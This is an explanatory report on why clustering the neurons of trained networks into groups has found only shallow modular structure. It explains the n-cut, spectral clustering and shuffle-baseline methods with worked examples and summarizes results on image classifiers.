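# Why dividing trained neural networks into groups of neurons has revealed only shallow modular structure

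## What it would mean to divide a network into modules

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function made of many small units, the neurons. Each neuron takes in numbers, combines them and passes on a single number, its activation. Every connection between two neurons has a weight, which fixes how strongly one neuron's activation affects the other. A typical neuron multiplies each incoming activation by the weight on that connection, adds up the products and a constant (the bias), and applies a simple function f to the total:

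activation = f(w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ + b)

A common choice of f turns negative totals into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. A weight near zero means the two neurons hardly affect each other.

Neurons are arranged in layers. The first layer receives the input, such as the pixels of an image. Each later layer receives activations from the layer before it, and the last layer gives the answer. During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights over many examples to reduce the loss, a number that measures how wrong the answers are. Nobody specifies what each neuron should do. Researchers can inspect every weight after training, but they learn very little from a list of several million weights about how the network gets its answers.

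What counts as one neuron depends on the kind of network. A convolutional network, common in image recognition, slides small filters across the whole picture, and researchers usually count all the responses of one filter (a channel) as one neuron. In a language model, a neuron is usually one hidden unit of a feed-forward layer, which processes each position in the text separately.

The basic experiment on a neuron is ablation, which means switching it off, usually by setting its activation to zero, and running the network again to see what got worse. If only one neuron in an image classifier detects dogs, the classifier should get worse at recognizing dogs without it. The result can depend on which other neurons are off. One reason to study neurons in groups is that if two neurons have the same function, each can look useless when ablated alone, because the other still performs it.

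### Why an analyst wants modules

A partition of a network puts every neuron into exactly one group. Assigning neurons to groups at random produces a partition, but it is hard to find one whose groups are modules, meaning that each does a distinct job with little interference from the rest. An analyst who had such a partition could study each group alone and then combine the findings.

Dividing a network into modules could reduce the number of interactions an analyst has to check. In a network of 1,000 neurons, any two might interact, which makes 499,500 pairs. If the neurons fall into two halves that affect each other only as wholes, there are 249,500 pairs inside the halves and one pair of halves, roughly half the original total. With ten groups of 100, the count falls to 49,545. If each of those groups splits again into ten groups of ten, it falls to 4,995, a hundredth of the original.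 Counting pairs is a crude measure of effort, but it explains why a division into a few big blocks would disappoint an analyst even if the blocks were real.

Engineers know these benefits from systems designed in parts. *A Review of Modularization Techniques in Artificial Neural Networks* (Amer and Maul, 2019) defines modularity as the property of a system that breaks down into "relatively independent, replicable, and composable subsystems". Each part handles its own subproblem, so an engineer can find and fix an error in one place, or add a function without redesigning the whole. A trained network comes with no designer's plan of its parts, and Amer and Maul note that people usually understand the problems they give to neural networks too poorly to break them into meaningful subproblems in advance.

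Individual neurons, layers and attention heads are the obvious units, but they are not much help either. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) treats dividing a network into these units as the naive approach to carving it "at its joints". (Attention heads are the components of a language model that move information between positions in the text.) *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) likewise counts decomposition among the field's core open problems, because neurons and attention heads often don't match any recognisable function. One response is to sort neurons into groups, since the right hundred neurons might together do one job even if each means little on its own.

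### The 2022 verdict

*Toward Transparent AI* (Räuker, Ho and colleagues, 2022) surveys methods for interpreting the insides of neural networks. It divides them into post hoc methods, which interpret a network after training, and intrinsic methods, which change the training so that the network is easier to study. Both categories include methods that work with modules.

Post hoc clustering groups the neurons of an ordinarily trained network without changing the network. Some methods use only the weights and need no data. Others group neurons by how they respond to inputs or affect outputs. Clustering works on networks that already exist and doesn't reduce their accuracy, but it can only find structure that training happened to produce.

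Modular training, which the survey calls intrinsic modularity, changes the loss, the starting weights or the architecture so that modules form during training. The most direct method is to build separate branches, which Räuker and colleagues call "hard" modularity. In their "softer" version, the modules stay connected but must compete for access to information. Either method may make the network less capable, and a branch may not do a job that a person would recognise.

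In their survey, Räuker and colleagues concluded that post hoc clustering methods had had "very limited success in finding highly-composite partitionings". They cited eight studies, three of them co-written by Stephen Casper, who also co-wrote the survey, so this was partly a researcher's judgement on his own work. In one sentence, they recommended combining post hoc partitioning with intrinsic modularity. This fits their broader complaint that most researchers study intrinsic and post hoc methods one at a time, even though almost any intrinsic method could work together with almost any post hoc one.

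The survey doesn't define "composite". It also uses "module" loosely, at one point for sets of redundant neurons, which an analyst would hardly want as the parts of an explanation. "Composite" may be borrowed from arithmetic, where a highly composite number has more divisors than any smaller number, but this is a guess. A better clue is that the survey's list of what a good interpretability method needs includes depth, the ability to explain complex subprocesses and not only the parts of a network that are easy to explain. A partition into two or three blocks, each as opaque as the original network, would do badly on depth even if the blocks were real.

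### Three tests for a partition

To judge the verdict, this report uses a working definition with three tests. The tests are this report's interpretation of the term, not the survey's.

**Separation** is the degree to which connections are strong within groups and weak between them. *Clusterability in Neural Networks* (2021) set out to measure it because splitting networks into meaningful clusters might make them easier for engineers to understand. Measuring separation requires only the weights, and there are several ways to score it.

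**Specialization** is the degree to which each group serves one function and that function depends on that group. An analyst cannot determine this from the wiring, because it concerns what the network does. Recording which inputs each neuron responds to is not enough either, because a neuron may respond strongly to an input and have no effect on the network's output.

The stricter standard, double dissociation, comes from the study of brain damage. Damage to one region impairs one function and spares another, and damage to a second region does the reverse. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, describe this as the gold standard for modularity in neuroscience. Both results are needed because, if ablating group A ruins a hard task and spares an easy one, the hard task may be more fragile, and ablating any other group of the same size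 might have had the same effect. If ablating group B then ruins the easy task and spares the hard one, fragility no longer explains the pattern.

The test for **composition** is whether the network has many parts whose distinct jobs build on each other, possibly in nested levels, to produce its behaviour. The survey's term "highly-composite" seems to refer to this, and Amer and Maul's "composable" expresses a similar idea. This test presupposes much of the other two, since groups must have distinct jobs before those jobs can be combined.

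### An example: adding two digits

A hypothetical network shows how much the tests' results can differ. Its task is to add two handwritten digits, each shown in a separate image. It has 200 hidden neurons (those between the input and the output) and 19 output neurons, one for each sum from 0 to 18. The network's answer is the sum whose output neuron has the highest activation.

Suppose that training leaves the hidden neurons in two halves of 100, with no connections between the halves. Each half receives both images, computes the whole sum and contributes to the output neurons. Shown a 7 and a 5, both halves push the output toward 12. Separation among the hidden neurons is perfect, because none of their connection weight crosses the boundary. But if the analyst ablates either half, the network can still add using the other, with perhaps a few more mistakes. Specialization fails because neither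 half has a distinct function, and composition fails because two copies of the same calculation do not build on each other. The analyst therefore learns almost nothing about how the network adds from finding this division.

*Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules* (2026) likewise points out that building separate modules into a network's architecture does not guarantee that they take on meaningful roles.

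Now suppose instead that one half receives only the left image and the other only the right. The left half ends in a neuron whose activation equals the left digit, a, and the right half ends in one whose activation equals the right digit, b. The output layer can then do the addition in a single step. Let the output neuron for the sum s compute

2s(a + b) − s²

This is largest when s = a + b. For a 7 and a 5, the neuron for 12 reaches 144, while its neighbours for 11 and 13 reach 143. Ablating the left half sets a to zero, so the network answers 5, and ablating the right half makes it answer 7. This is a double dissociation, because each half is necessary for one digit and irrelevant to the other.

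This network and the previous one both have two halves with no connections between their hidden neurons, so their partitions look equally good and only the ablations distinguish them. The second partition is correct but shallow, and it barely begins to pass the test of composition. Its two parts meet only at the output, and we still don't know how each block of 100 neurons turns pixels into a digit.

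A composite partition would also divide these modules into smaller groups. Inside each reader, some groups would detect strokes, others would combine the strokes into loops and bars, and another would identify the digit. The addition module might also have parts, with one group computing the last digit of the sum and another determining whether to carry a ten. Each of these claims implies a prediction about what happens when a group is removed. Without the carrying group, the network should give 2 for 7 plus 5 but still give 7 for 3 plus 4. Without the group that finds loops in the left image, it should misread a 6 or an 8 on the left but still read a 1 correctly. An analyst who confirmed enough of these predictions could explain the whole network level by level.

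The tests also conflict. Parts that build on one another have to be connected, because a group that detects strokes is useless unless later neurons receive its output. The two redundant halves could be perfectly separate because neither used the other's output. A network with many parts that build on one another will pass many signals between its groups, so a method that rewards only separation may select the less interesting partition.

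Specialization also becomes harder to identify. Ablating an early group disturbs everything that depends on it, so the analyst has to determine which information was lost as well as whether the final answer got worse.

### Three explanations of the weak results

There are three competing explanations for why clustering has found so little composite structure, though different ones could be true of different networks.

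- Ordinary training rarely produces separate modules, so there is little to find: *Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), for all the optimism of its title, describes trained networks as "still rather monolithic in an absolute sense".
- Modules exist but are not groups of neurons, because, as Saha and colleagues argue, separate functions can occupy separate subspaces (sets of directions in a layer's activations) while every neuron takes part in several of them.
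- Modules made of neurons do exist, at least in language models, and better searches find them.

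## How neurons are grouped and how a grouping is scored

Most methods for grouping neurons start by giving each pair of neurons a number that measures how closely the two are related. These numbers form a graph in which each neuron is a node and each related pair is joined by an edge, with the pair's number as its weight. An algorithm then searches for groups with heavy edges inside them and light edges between them. Researchers differ most over what the edges should measure, so two methods can divide the same network differently.

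### Turning weights into a graph

Filan, Casper and colleagues set out the best-known weight-based method in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*. The method represents a network of fully connected layers as a graph in which every neuron is a node, including the input pixels and the output neurons. Two neurons in adjacent layers share an edge if the weight between them is nonzero, and the edge's weight is the absolute value of the network weight. The graph has no edges between neurons in the same layer and does not include biases. It also excludes neurons that have lost all their connections to pruning (the deletion of small weights).

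A weight only roughly indicates how much one neuron influences another, because a large weight from a neuron whose activation is almost always zero has almost no effect on the next layer.

In a convolutional network, each channel becomes a node. A small grid of weights, often three by three, connects it to each channel in the next layer. Filan and colleagues add up the absolute values in each grid (its L1 norm) to get the edge weight. Many convolutional networks also use batch normalization, a step between layers that divides each channel's values by a running estimate of their standard deviation and multiplies them by a learned factor, γ. Since this changes how strongly one channel affects the next, they apply the same division and multiplication to the weights. They partition only the convolutional part of the network, leaving out the input layer and the fully connected layers at the end.

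### Normalized cut

The search needs a definition of a good partition. A neuron's degree is the sum of the weights of its edges, and the volume of a group, vol(X), is the sum of its neurons' degrees. Let W(X, rest) be the total weight of the edges that leave group X. For a partition into k groups X₁ to Xₖ, the normalized cut is

n-cut = W(X₁, rest)/vol(X₁) + … + W(Xₖ, rest)/vol(Xₖ)

A lower n-cut means better separation. *A Tutorial on Spectral Clustering* (von Luxburg, 2007) explains that minimizing the cut weight alone often just separates one node from all the others. Dividing by each group's total edge weight discourages this. Cutting off a weakly connected neuron adds little cut weight, but all of the neuron's edge weight leaves its one-member group, so that group contributes 1 to the n-cut, the most any group can.

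In a small example of the n-cut calculation, layer one has neurons a and c, and layer two has neurons b and d. The edges a–b and c–d have weight 3, while a–d and c–b have weight 1. Every neuron has degree 4, so any group of two has volume 8. If the groups are {a, b} and {c, d}, the two edges of weight 1 run between them, for a total of 2, and the n-cut is 2/8 + 2/8 = 0.5. If the groups are {a, d} and {b, c}, the two edges of weight 3 run between them, for a total of 6, and the n-cut is 6/8 + 6/8 = 1.5.

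The n-cut can also be read as a probability. Suppose we choose one of the k groups at random, then choose one of the edge ends attached to its neurons, with probability proportional to the edge's weight. The probability that this edge leaves the group is the n-cut divided by k. For the better partition above, it is 0.5/2, or one in four.

N-cuts for different numbers of groups are not comparable. In a large network split at random into k equal groups, about 1 − 1/k of each group's edge weight leaves the group, so the n-cut is about k − 1, or about 1 for two groups and 11 for twelve. N-cuts from different papers may also not be comparable, because some authors, including von Luxburg, put a factor of ½ in front of the sum.

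### Spectral clustering

Nobody can try every partition. There are about 10⁶⁰ ways to split even 200 neurons into two groups, and finding the lowest n-cut is an NP-hard problem, meaning that no known algorithm solves it quickly in all cases. Spectral clustering solves an easier problem and converts the answer back into groups. Filan and colleagues used a version by Shi and Malik, with k set to 12 in their main experiments:

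1. Put the edge weights in a matrix A, with one row and one column per neuron, and put the degrees on the diagonal of a second matrix, D.
2. Compute the normalized Laplacian, D⁻¹(D − A).
3. Find the k eigenvectors of this matrix with the smallest eigenvalues. (An eigenvector is a list of numbers, here one per neuron, that the matrix multiplies by a single factor, its eigenvalue.)
4. Give each neuron the k numbers at its position in those eigenvectors, and treat them as the coordinates of a point.
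5. Sort the points into k groups with k-means, an algorithm that assigns each point to the nearest of k centres, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats until the groups settle.

The Laplacian is useful because it turns cutting a graph into a sum of squares. Suppose each neuron i has a label fᵢ. Then

fᵀ(D − A)f = sum over all pairs of Aᵢⱼ(fᵢ − fⱼ)²

If the labels are +1 in one group and −1 in the other, pairs inside a group contribute nothing, and each edge between the groups contributes four times its weight. For two groups of equal volume, minimizing this sum is the same as minimizing n-cut. Groups of unequal volume need different label values, but the argument is the same. The problem is hard because the labels can take only two values. If they can be any real numbers, it becomes a standard linear algebra problem that the eigenvectors solve.

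For the four neurons, in the order a, b, c, d, the eigenvalues are 0, 0.5, 1.5 and 2. The first eigenvector, (1, 1, 1, 1), has the same value for every neuron, so it doesn't separate them. The second is (1, 1, −1, −1). With k = 2, neurons a and b are at the point (1, 1) and c and d are at (1, −1), so k-means easily finds the two groups. The second eigenvalue equals the n-cut of this partition, 0.5, because the example is symmetrical.

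If a graph consisted of k pieces with no edges between them, spectral clustering would place all the neurons in a piece at the same point. In real networks, weak edges between the pieces spread the points out a little, and stronger ones make the groups harder to tell apart. Von Luxburg warns that the method is not guaranteed to find a partition close to the best one, and that it is popular mainly because it is easy to compute.

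### Two other scores

Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks*, use a simpler score for the connections between two layers. The within-group weight share is

C = (sum of squared weights inside groups) / (sum of all squared weights)

The score that Golechha and colleagues call "clusterability" runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better. Filan and colleagues use the same word for low n-cut. With k equal groups chosen at random, a connection has a 1/k chance of having both ends in the same group, so a random grouping scores 1/k on average. The score uses squared weights, so one weight of 3 counts as much as nine weights of 1. To find the groups, Golechha and colleagues adapt spectral clustering to a single layer's connections. They build the graph either from the weights or from how similarly the weights' gradients behave during training,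 on the theory that weights that change together belong to the same mechanism.

Newman's modularity, Q, comes from research on social and other networks. For each group, let e be the fraction of the graph's total edge weight that lies inside the group, and let v be the group's volume as a fraction of the total volume. Then

Q = sum over groups of (e − v²)

The term v² is the weight one would expect inside the group if edges were placed at random while each neuron kept its degree. Without this term, putting every neuron in one group would always get the highest score, but subtracting it gives that partition a score of 1 − 1 = 0. An algorithm that maximizes Q can therefore determine the number of groups, whereas spectral clustering requires that number, k, to be set in advance.

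These are the three scores for each way of pairing up the four neurons:

| Groups | n-cut (lower is better) | C (higher is better) | Q (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| {a, b} and {c, d} | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.25 |
| {a, d} and {b, c} | 1.5 | 0.1 | −0.25 |
| {a, c} and {b, d} | 2 | 0 | −0.5 |

All three give the same order. The first partition keeps 75% of the edge weight inside its groups, but its C is 0.9 (18 out of 20) because of the squaring.

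### Grouping neurons with similar connections

The last row of the table puts each layer in its own group and gets the worst scores. Watanabe, Hiramatsu and Kashino (2017), in *Modular Representation of Layered Neural Networks*, raised this problem as an objection to standard methods for finding communities in networks. Those methods assume that members of a community connect mostly to each other. Neurons in the same layer never connect to each other, so a and c would score badly as a group even if they did exactly the same job. The objection is right about groups within a layer, but it has less force against Filan and colleagues, whose groups can span several layers and contain the connections between them.

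Watanabe and colleagues instead put two neurons of a layer in the same community if they have similar connections to the layers before and after. They first choose a threshold and keep only the connections whose absolute weight reaches it. All the surviving connections count equally. Each community c then has three sets of parameters: its share of the layer's neurons, π(c); the probability τ(c, i) that an incoming connection comes from neuron i in the previous layer; and the probability τ′(c, j) that an outgoing connection goes to neuron j in the next. The probability that a neuron belongs to community c is proportional to

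π(c) × (product of τ over its incoming connections) × (product of τ′ over its outgoing connections)

The parameters and the memberships are both unknown at the start, so the expectation-maximization (EM) algorithm begins with a guess at the parameters, computes the memberships from them, re-estimates the parameters from the memberships, and repeats. Watanabe and colleagues run 200 rounds from each of ten random starts, keep the result with the highest likelihood, and assign each neuron to its most probable community.

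In the four-neuron example, a threshold of 2 leaves only the connections a–b and c–d. Neurons a and c then have different connections, so they can belong to different communities. With a threshold of 0.5, all four connections remain and count equally. Neurons a and c then have identical connections, so the method must put them in the same community.

To draw a simplified map of the network, the researchers replace the many connections between two communities with one "bundled" connection. Under one of their rules, they draw it if the fraction of possible connections that exist exceeds a second threshold. In a follow-up, *Understanding Community Structure in Layered Neural Networks* (2018), they acknowledge that the final structure, and therefore what an analyst would conclude about each community's role, changes greatly with this threshold. To address this, they measure how much each input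 affects a community and how much the community affects each output.

Q needs an adjustment here as well. Watanabe and colleagues compute it on a new graph in which the weight of the edge between two neurons is the number of neurons that connect to both. Neurons in the same layer can have heavy edges between them in this graph, so a community within a layer can get a high Q.

### Edges from activations

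Two neurons can behave alike without being connected. *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks* (Hod, Filan and colleagues, 2021) therefore builds graphs from activations as well as from weights. It runs the network on a set of inputs and gives each pair of neurons an edge whose weight is the squared Spearman correlation of their activity. Spearman correlation compares ranks. If one neuron's values on three images are 1, 2 and 10, and another's are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, the correlation is perfect because both sets of values put the images in the same order. This suits neural networks, where the relationship between two neurons' activity need not be linear. Squaring removes the sign, so neurons whose activity reliably moves in opposite directions also get a heavy edge.

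Hod and colleagues record each neuron's total input before the step that sets negative values to zero, because a strongly negative total may carry information that this step removes. For a convolutional channel, they sum the absolute values of its responses to each image. The resulting graph is much denser than one built from weights, because any two neurons can have an edge between them, including two in the same layer. They then apply the same spectral clustering, with 16 groups for small and medium networks and 32 for large ones, either to the whole network at once or to one layer at a time together with its neighbouring layers.

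### Upstream and downstream similarity

Correlation concerns how neurons respond to inputs, but an analyst may care more about how they affect the output. In *Clustering units in neural networks*, Lange, Rolnick and Kording (2022) call measures of the first kind "upstream" and measures of the second kind "downstream". They define two of each, all averaged over K inputs. In the formulas below, hᵢ is the activation of neuron i, and a derivative such as ∂hᵢ/∂p is the rate at which hᵢ changes as p changes.

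The first upstream measure is the absolute covariance of two neurons' activations, which is large if they rise and fall together across inputs:

S_cov(i, j) = |sum over inputs of (hᵢ − mean of hᵢ)(hⱼ − mean of hⱼ)| / (K − 1)

The second is input sensitivity. It is large if small changes to the same pixels p affect both neurons:

S_in(i, j) = |sum over inputs and pixels of (∂hᵢ/∂p)(∂hⱼ/∂p)| / K

Output sensitivity, the first downstream measure, is large if both neurons affect the same output neurons yₛ:

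S_out(i, j) = |sum over inputs and output neurons of (∂yₛ/∂hᵢ)(∂yₛ/∂hⱼ)| / K

The other downstream measure uses the second derivative of the loss. It is large if changing one neuron's activation changes how much the loss depends on the other:

S_loss(i, j) = |sum over inputs of ∂²loss/∂hᵢ∂hⱼ| / K

Each measure also has a normalized version, S(i, j)/√(S(i, i)S(j, j)), which lies between 0 and 1 and keeps a few highly variable neurons from dominating the result. That makes eight measures. For each one, Lange and colleagues take a single hidden layer, discard each neuron's similarity to itself, search for the partition with the highest Q, and use that Q as the layer's modularity score.

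Upstream and downstream measures can disagree completely. In the second digit-adding network described earlier, one hidden neuron held the left digit, another held the right digit, and the output neuron for each sum s received both with the same weight, 2s. If the two digits are independent, the covariance of these hidden neurons is zero. Their input sensitivity is also zero, because they depend on different images. But both affect every output neuron in the same way, so their normalized output sensitivity is 1, the maximum. The second-derivative measure is also 1, because the loss depends only on the two digits' sum. An analyst using the upstream measures would therefore report two separate digit readers, while one using the downstream measures would report a single group that supplies the adder, and both descriptions would be true.

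### Comparing a network with its own shuffled weights

A low n-cut alone is weak evidence of modular structure, because even in a network with random weights, a search will find a partition with a lower n-cut than a random partition has. This is easier when a few weights are large and the rest are close to zero, since the search can often keep most of the large weights inside groups, whatever the network has learned.

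Filan and colleagues therefore compare each network with a shuffle baseline. They randomly rearrange the weights within each layer, cluster the shuffled network from scratch, and compute its n-cut. They do this 50 times. For convolutional networks, they build the graph first and shuffle the edges between channels, which keeps each grid of weights intact. Shuffling changes the arrangement of a layer's weights but not their sizes, so if a trained network has a lower n-cut than its shuffles, the arrangement must be the reason. They report a p-value and a Z-score, which is the number of standard deviations between the network's n-cut and the average n-cut of its shuffles. A network with a lower n-cut than all 50 shuffles gets a p-value just below 0.02.

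The four-neuron network shows why the baseline matters. There are six ways to place two weights of 3 and two weights of 1 on its four connections. In two of them, the heavy edges form separate pairs and the best n-cut for two groups is 0.5. In the other four, both heavy edges meet at one neuron and the best n-cut is about 1.07. The original network has the better score of 0.5, but so do a third of all shuffles, so the score isn't evidence that training arranged the weights.

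A shuffled network usually can't perform the original task, so this baseline can only test separation. To find out whether the groups do anything distinctive, researchers need to compare them with other groups of neurons in the unshuffled trained network.

### Importance and coherence

Hod and colleagues wanted a test that could run on many networks without a person inspecting every group. They began with an ideal modular network, where every subtask is necessary, only one group performs each subtask, and each group performs only one subtask. Each group in such a network should have what they call importance, meaning that removing the group hurts the network's performance, and coherence, meaning that its neurons respond to related features of the input.

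Because early and late layers represent an image differently, Hod and colleagues split any cluster that spans several layers into one group per layer. They compare each group with 19 random groups of the same size from the same layer. They match size and layer because removing 40 neurons usually does more damage than removing four, and some layers are more fragile than others. They leave out groups of one neuron and groups that fill a whole layer, since a comparison would mean little.

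A group's importance is the network's accuracy on test images minus its accuracy after the group is ablated. Ablating a group here means setting all weights into and out of its neurons to zero.

Hod and colleagues measure coherence in three ways. The first uses ablation again, but measures the drop in accuracy for each class of image and subtracts the smallest drop from the largest. If removing a group lowers accuracy by 30 percentage points on trucks and 2 on cats, the range is 28, which suggests that the group matters especially for trucks. The other two use feature visualization, which adjusts an image's pixels step by step to make chosen neurons respond as strongly as possible. The researchers do this for a whole group at once and record how strong the response becomes. If a single image can strongly excite all the neurons in a group, those neurons probably detect related things. The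 researchers also feed the finished image to the network and measure the entropy of its output, which is low when the network assigns most of the probability to one class.

Both properties are stand-ins for specialization, and they can mislead. Neurons that duplicate one another respond to the same image, so a group of copies would be coherent without being an interesting module, as Hod and colleagues acknowledge. Importance can instead miss a module, as with the two redundant halves of the first digit-adding network, where removing either half hardly changes the answers. Even perfect scores would not identify a group's subtask or show how the groups work together.

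### The Fisher statistic

A network may contain dozens of groups, each with its own comparison. To combine them, Hod and colleagues rank each group among its 19 random counterparts, which gives 20 possible places. They convert the place to a percentile p, where low means more important or more coherent: 0.025 for first place, 0.075 for second, and so on down to 0.975 for last. The Fisher statistic for n groups is the average of −log p:

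F = −(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ)/n

If the clustering were no better than chance, all 20 places would be equally likely and F would average 0.98, or exactly 1 with infinitely many random groups for comparison. Higher values mean that more groups rank near the top than expected by chance. Multiplying F by 2n gives a quantity that follows a chi-squared distribution with 2n degrees of freedom, which yields a p-value. Because the researchers test many combinations of network, clustering method and measure, they also correct for the number of tests.

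The logarithm makes the statistic very sensitive to a few high-ranking groups. A group ranked first adds 3.69 to the sum, while a group ranked last adds only 0.03. If three of a network's ten groups rank first and the other seven rank last, F is about 1.12, which is above chance, even though those seven groups are less important than every random group they were compared with.

Hod and colleagues accept this because they want to know whether clustering finds any unusual groups that deserve a closer look. For the typical group they report a separate effect measure, the average of 2x/(x + μ), where x is a group's score and μ is the mean score of its random counterparts. A value of 1 means no difference, and 1.05 means the group scores roughly 10% higher than its counterparts. A method can therefore have a Fisher statistic well above 0.98 and an effect measure below 1 on the same network. The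 effect measure is more relevant for explaining a whole network through its groups, because that would require nearly every group to have a distinct job.

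## What clustering found in trained networks

Most experiments on post hoc clustering date from 2020 to 2022, which makes them old for this field. Nearly all used image classifiers, either small ones or well-known designs from the mid-2010s. The networks were trained on a few standard labelled image datasets: MNIST (handwritten digits), Fashion-MNIST (items of clothing), CIFAR-10 (small photographs of ten kinds of object, such as cats and trucks) and ImageNet (a much larger set of photographs in 1,000 classes).

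### Four groups

*Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular* trained fully connected networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons each, then pruned 90% of the weights while training continued. It split each network's neurons into four groups by spectral clustering and compared the network's n-cut with the n-cuts of 320 shuffled copies.

All ten Fashion-MNIST networks and seven of the ten MNIST networks had lower n-cuts than all 320 of their shuffles, but only one of the ten CIFAR-10 networks did. Five of the CIFAR-10 networks had higher n-cuts than all their shuffles, so they would have been easier to divide with their weights shuffled.

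Training with dropout, which sets the activations of randomly chosen neurons to zero at each step, changed the results. All the MNIST and Fashion-MNIST networks and nine of the ten CIFAR-10 networks divided into groups more cleanly than all their shuffled versions. The researchers had thought dropout might make networks harder to divide, because no neuron could rely on just a few others. Higher accuracy can't be the reason for the CIFAR-10 result, since those networks still classified only about 42% of test images correctly, as they had without dropout.

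A small difference was enough for a trained network to beat its shuffles. On MNIST without dropout, the average n-cut was 2.00 for trained networks and 2.04 for their shuffles. Dividing by four gives the average share of a group's connection weight that leaves the group, which was 50% for the trained networks and 51% for the shuffles. The lowest average share was 43%, for Fashion-MNIST with dropout, against 50% for the shuffles. In untrained networks the share was about 60%. Because so much connection weight still left the groups after training, the researchers called trained networks monolithic.

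### Twelve groups

The researchers replaced this work in 2021 with two larger studies. For the first, *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, they used 12 groups and 50 shuffles, and trained five networks in each condition. The fully connected networks had the same shape as before. Their n-cuts were between 10.2 and 10.4 before training, and these were the averages afterwards:

| Training | MNIST | MNIST shuffles | Fashion-MNIST | Fashion-MNIST shuffles |
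|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither dropout nor pruning | 10.02 | 10.17 | 9.88 | 10.08 |
| Dropout | 9.97 | 10.30 | 9.70 | 10.05 |
| Pruning | 8.88 | 9.18 | 8.69 | 9.03 |
| Dropout and pruning | 8.35 | 9.25 | 8.11 | 9.13 |

Every network in the table had a lower n-cut than all 50 of its shuffles, but the partitions are still poor. With 12 equal groups chosen at random, about 92% (11/12) of each group's connection weight would go to other groups. Spectral clustering lowers this to about 86% in an untrained network and about 83% in one trained without dropout or pruning. Even the lowest n-cut in the table, 8.11, means that 68% of a typical group's connection weight goes to other groups.

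A network can therefore have an n-cut many standard deviations below that of its shuffles and still be badly separated. On MNIST with dropout and pruning, the average n-cut of the trained networks was about 23 standard deviations below that of their shuffles, yet 70% of their connection weight left the groups, compared with 77% in the shuffles. The difference is so large in standard deviations because each shuffle scatters about 40,000 surviving weights at random, and with so many weights the n-cut comes out almost the same every time.

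Pruning lowers the n-cut more than anything else in the table, but mostly because any sparse network is easier to divide. On MNIST without dropout, pruning lowered the trained networks' n-cut by 1.14 and that of their shuffles by 0.98. A further test suggests that the choice of which connections to prune also helps lower the n-cut. Filan and colleagues made a second set of shuffles in which they shuffled the weights only among the surviving connections. These had lower n-cuts than the ordinary shuffles, though not as low as the trained networks.

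The results were similar with four, seven and ten groups, but not with two. When Filan and colleagues used two groups, none of 40 pruned networks had a lower n-cut than all its shuffled versions, and the average n-cuts were between 0.31 and 0.33 for trained and shuffled networks alike. A likely reason is that the algorithm separated the early layers from the late ones. If all connections in such a network had equal weight, a cut between the first and second hidden layers would have an n-cut of 0.34. Shuffling the weights within each layer does not affect this cut, so a trained network has no advantage over its shuffled versions. Some of the separation in the finer partitions may also come from the order of the layers, which is already known without clustering.

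The choice of regularization, an extra term in the loss that penalizes large weights, had erratic effects. With an L1 penalty, which adds up the absolute values of the weights, the pruned MNIST networks had an average n-cut of 10.06, while their shuffles averaged 2.72. An L2 penalty, which adds up the squares, occasionally produced an n-cut near zero, apparently because a few small groups of neurons had become practically disconnected from the rest. The researchers retrained those networks until the n-cut was well above zero. This was reasonable, since the original scores did not reflect the structure of most of the network, but the need for retraining is another reason not to treat a low n-cut as proof of useful modules.

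### Separation without subtasks

Filan and colleagues tested whether learning causes the separation or whether any long series of weight updates would. They trained networks on images of random noise with random labels. With 60,000 images, the networks could not learn the labels, and after pruning none of the 20 networks separated more cleanly than all its shuffles. They then cut the number of images to 3,000 and trained for longer. The ten networks without dropout memorized every label, and each separated more cleanly than all its shuffles.

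So separation seems to come from learning. But networks that had memorized noise had an average n-cut of 8.75, about the same as networks that had learned real digits (8.88) or clothing (8.69). Random noise with random labels has no strokes, sleeves or other meaningful parts for a module to specialize in. If a network can reach the usual n-cut without meaningful subtasks to learn, that n-cut is weak evidence that other networks have divided their tasks into subtasks.

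### Convolutional networks

The results for convolutional networks were less consistent. Filan and colleagues trained small networks with three convolutional layers on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. Of the ten trained without regularization or dropout, only one was more clusterable than all its shuffled copies before pruning, and none was afterward. With an L2 penalty, all ten were more clusterable than their shuffled copies before pruning, by a wide margin on MNIST (8.05 against 10.25 for the shuffled copies, where lower is more clusterable), but pruning erased this advantage.

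On CIFAR-10 they used a version of VGG-16, a much deeper convolutional network. Without dropout or pruning, the trained networks had an average n-cut of 8.19, compared with 3.82 for their shuffles. With both, the trained networks averaged 6.34 and the shuffles 7.98, and each of the five networks had a lower n-cut than all its shuffles. The researchers note that dropout is standard practice but pruning is not, so the training method that produced this result was not the usual one for such a network.

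They also tested six networks that other people had trained on ImageNet. Each beat at least 99 of 100 shuffles:

| Network | n-cut | Average n-cut of shuffles | Share of weight leaving a typical group |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 7.800 | 8.213 | 65% |
| VGG-19 | 7.330 | 7.655 | 61% |
| ResNet-18 | 7.90 | 8.51 | 66% |
| ResNet-34 | 6.318 | 6.375 | 53% |
| ResNet-50 | 4.125 | 4.185 | 34% |
| Inception-V3 | 2.906 | 2.938 | 24% |

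In Inception-V3, three-quarters of a typical group's weight stays inside the group, but the network's shuffled versions are almost as modular. Filan and colleagues attribute the low n-cut to the architecture, in which many layers are built as parallel branches. Shuffling rearranges connections only within each layer, so it keeps the branches. Only the gap between a network and its shuffled versions depends on how training arranged the weights. That gap is about 1% of the n-cut for Inception-V3, ResNet-34 and ResNet-50, and no more than about 7% for any of the six networks.

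### A 2025 measurement

Golechha and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in 2025 with a different score, before they trained networks with a modularity loss. They measured the within-group weight share, C, in a small convolutional network trained normally on CIFAR-10. With two groups, C was 0.6, where chance is 0.5, and it fell as the number of groups rose. Clustering by gradients worked a little better than clustering by weights, but the researchers still described the groups as "highly enmeshed".

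Even a C of 0.6 may overstate how modular the network is. Chance is 1/k only if the groups are equal in size, and spectral clustering does not guarantee that. If one group contained 72% of the neurons on each side of the connections and the other contained 28%, randomly shuffling the weights would give an average C of 0.72² + 0.28², which is also about 0.6. Comparing the measured value with a shuffle baseline would show whether it reflects anything the network learned.

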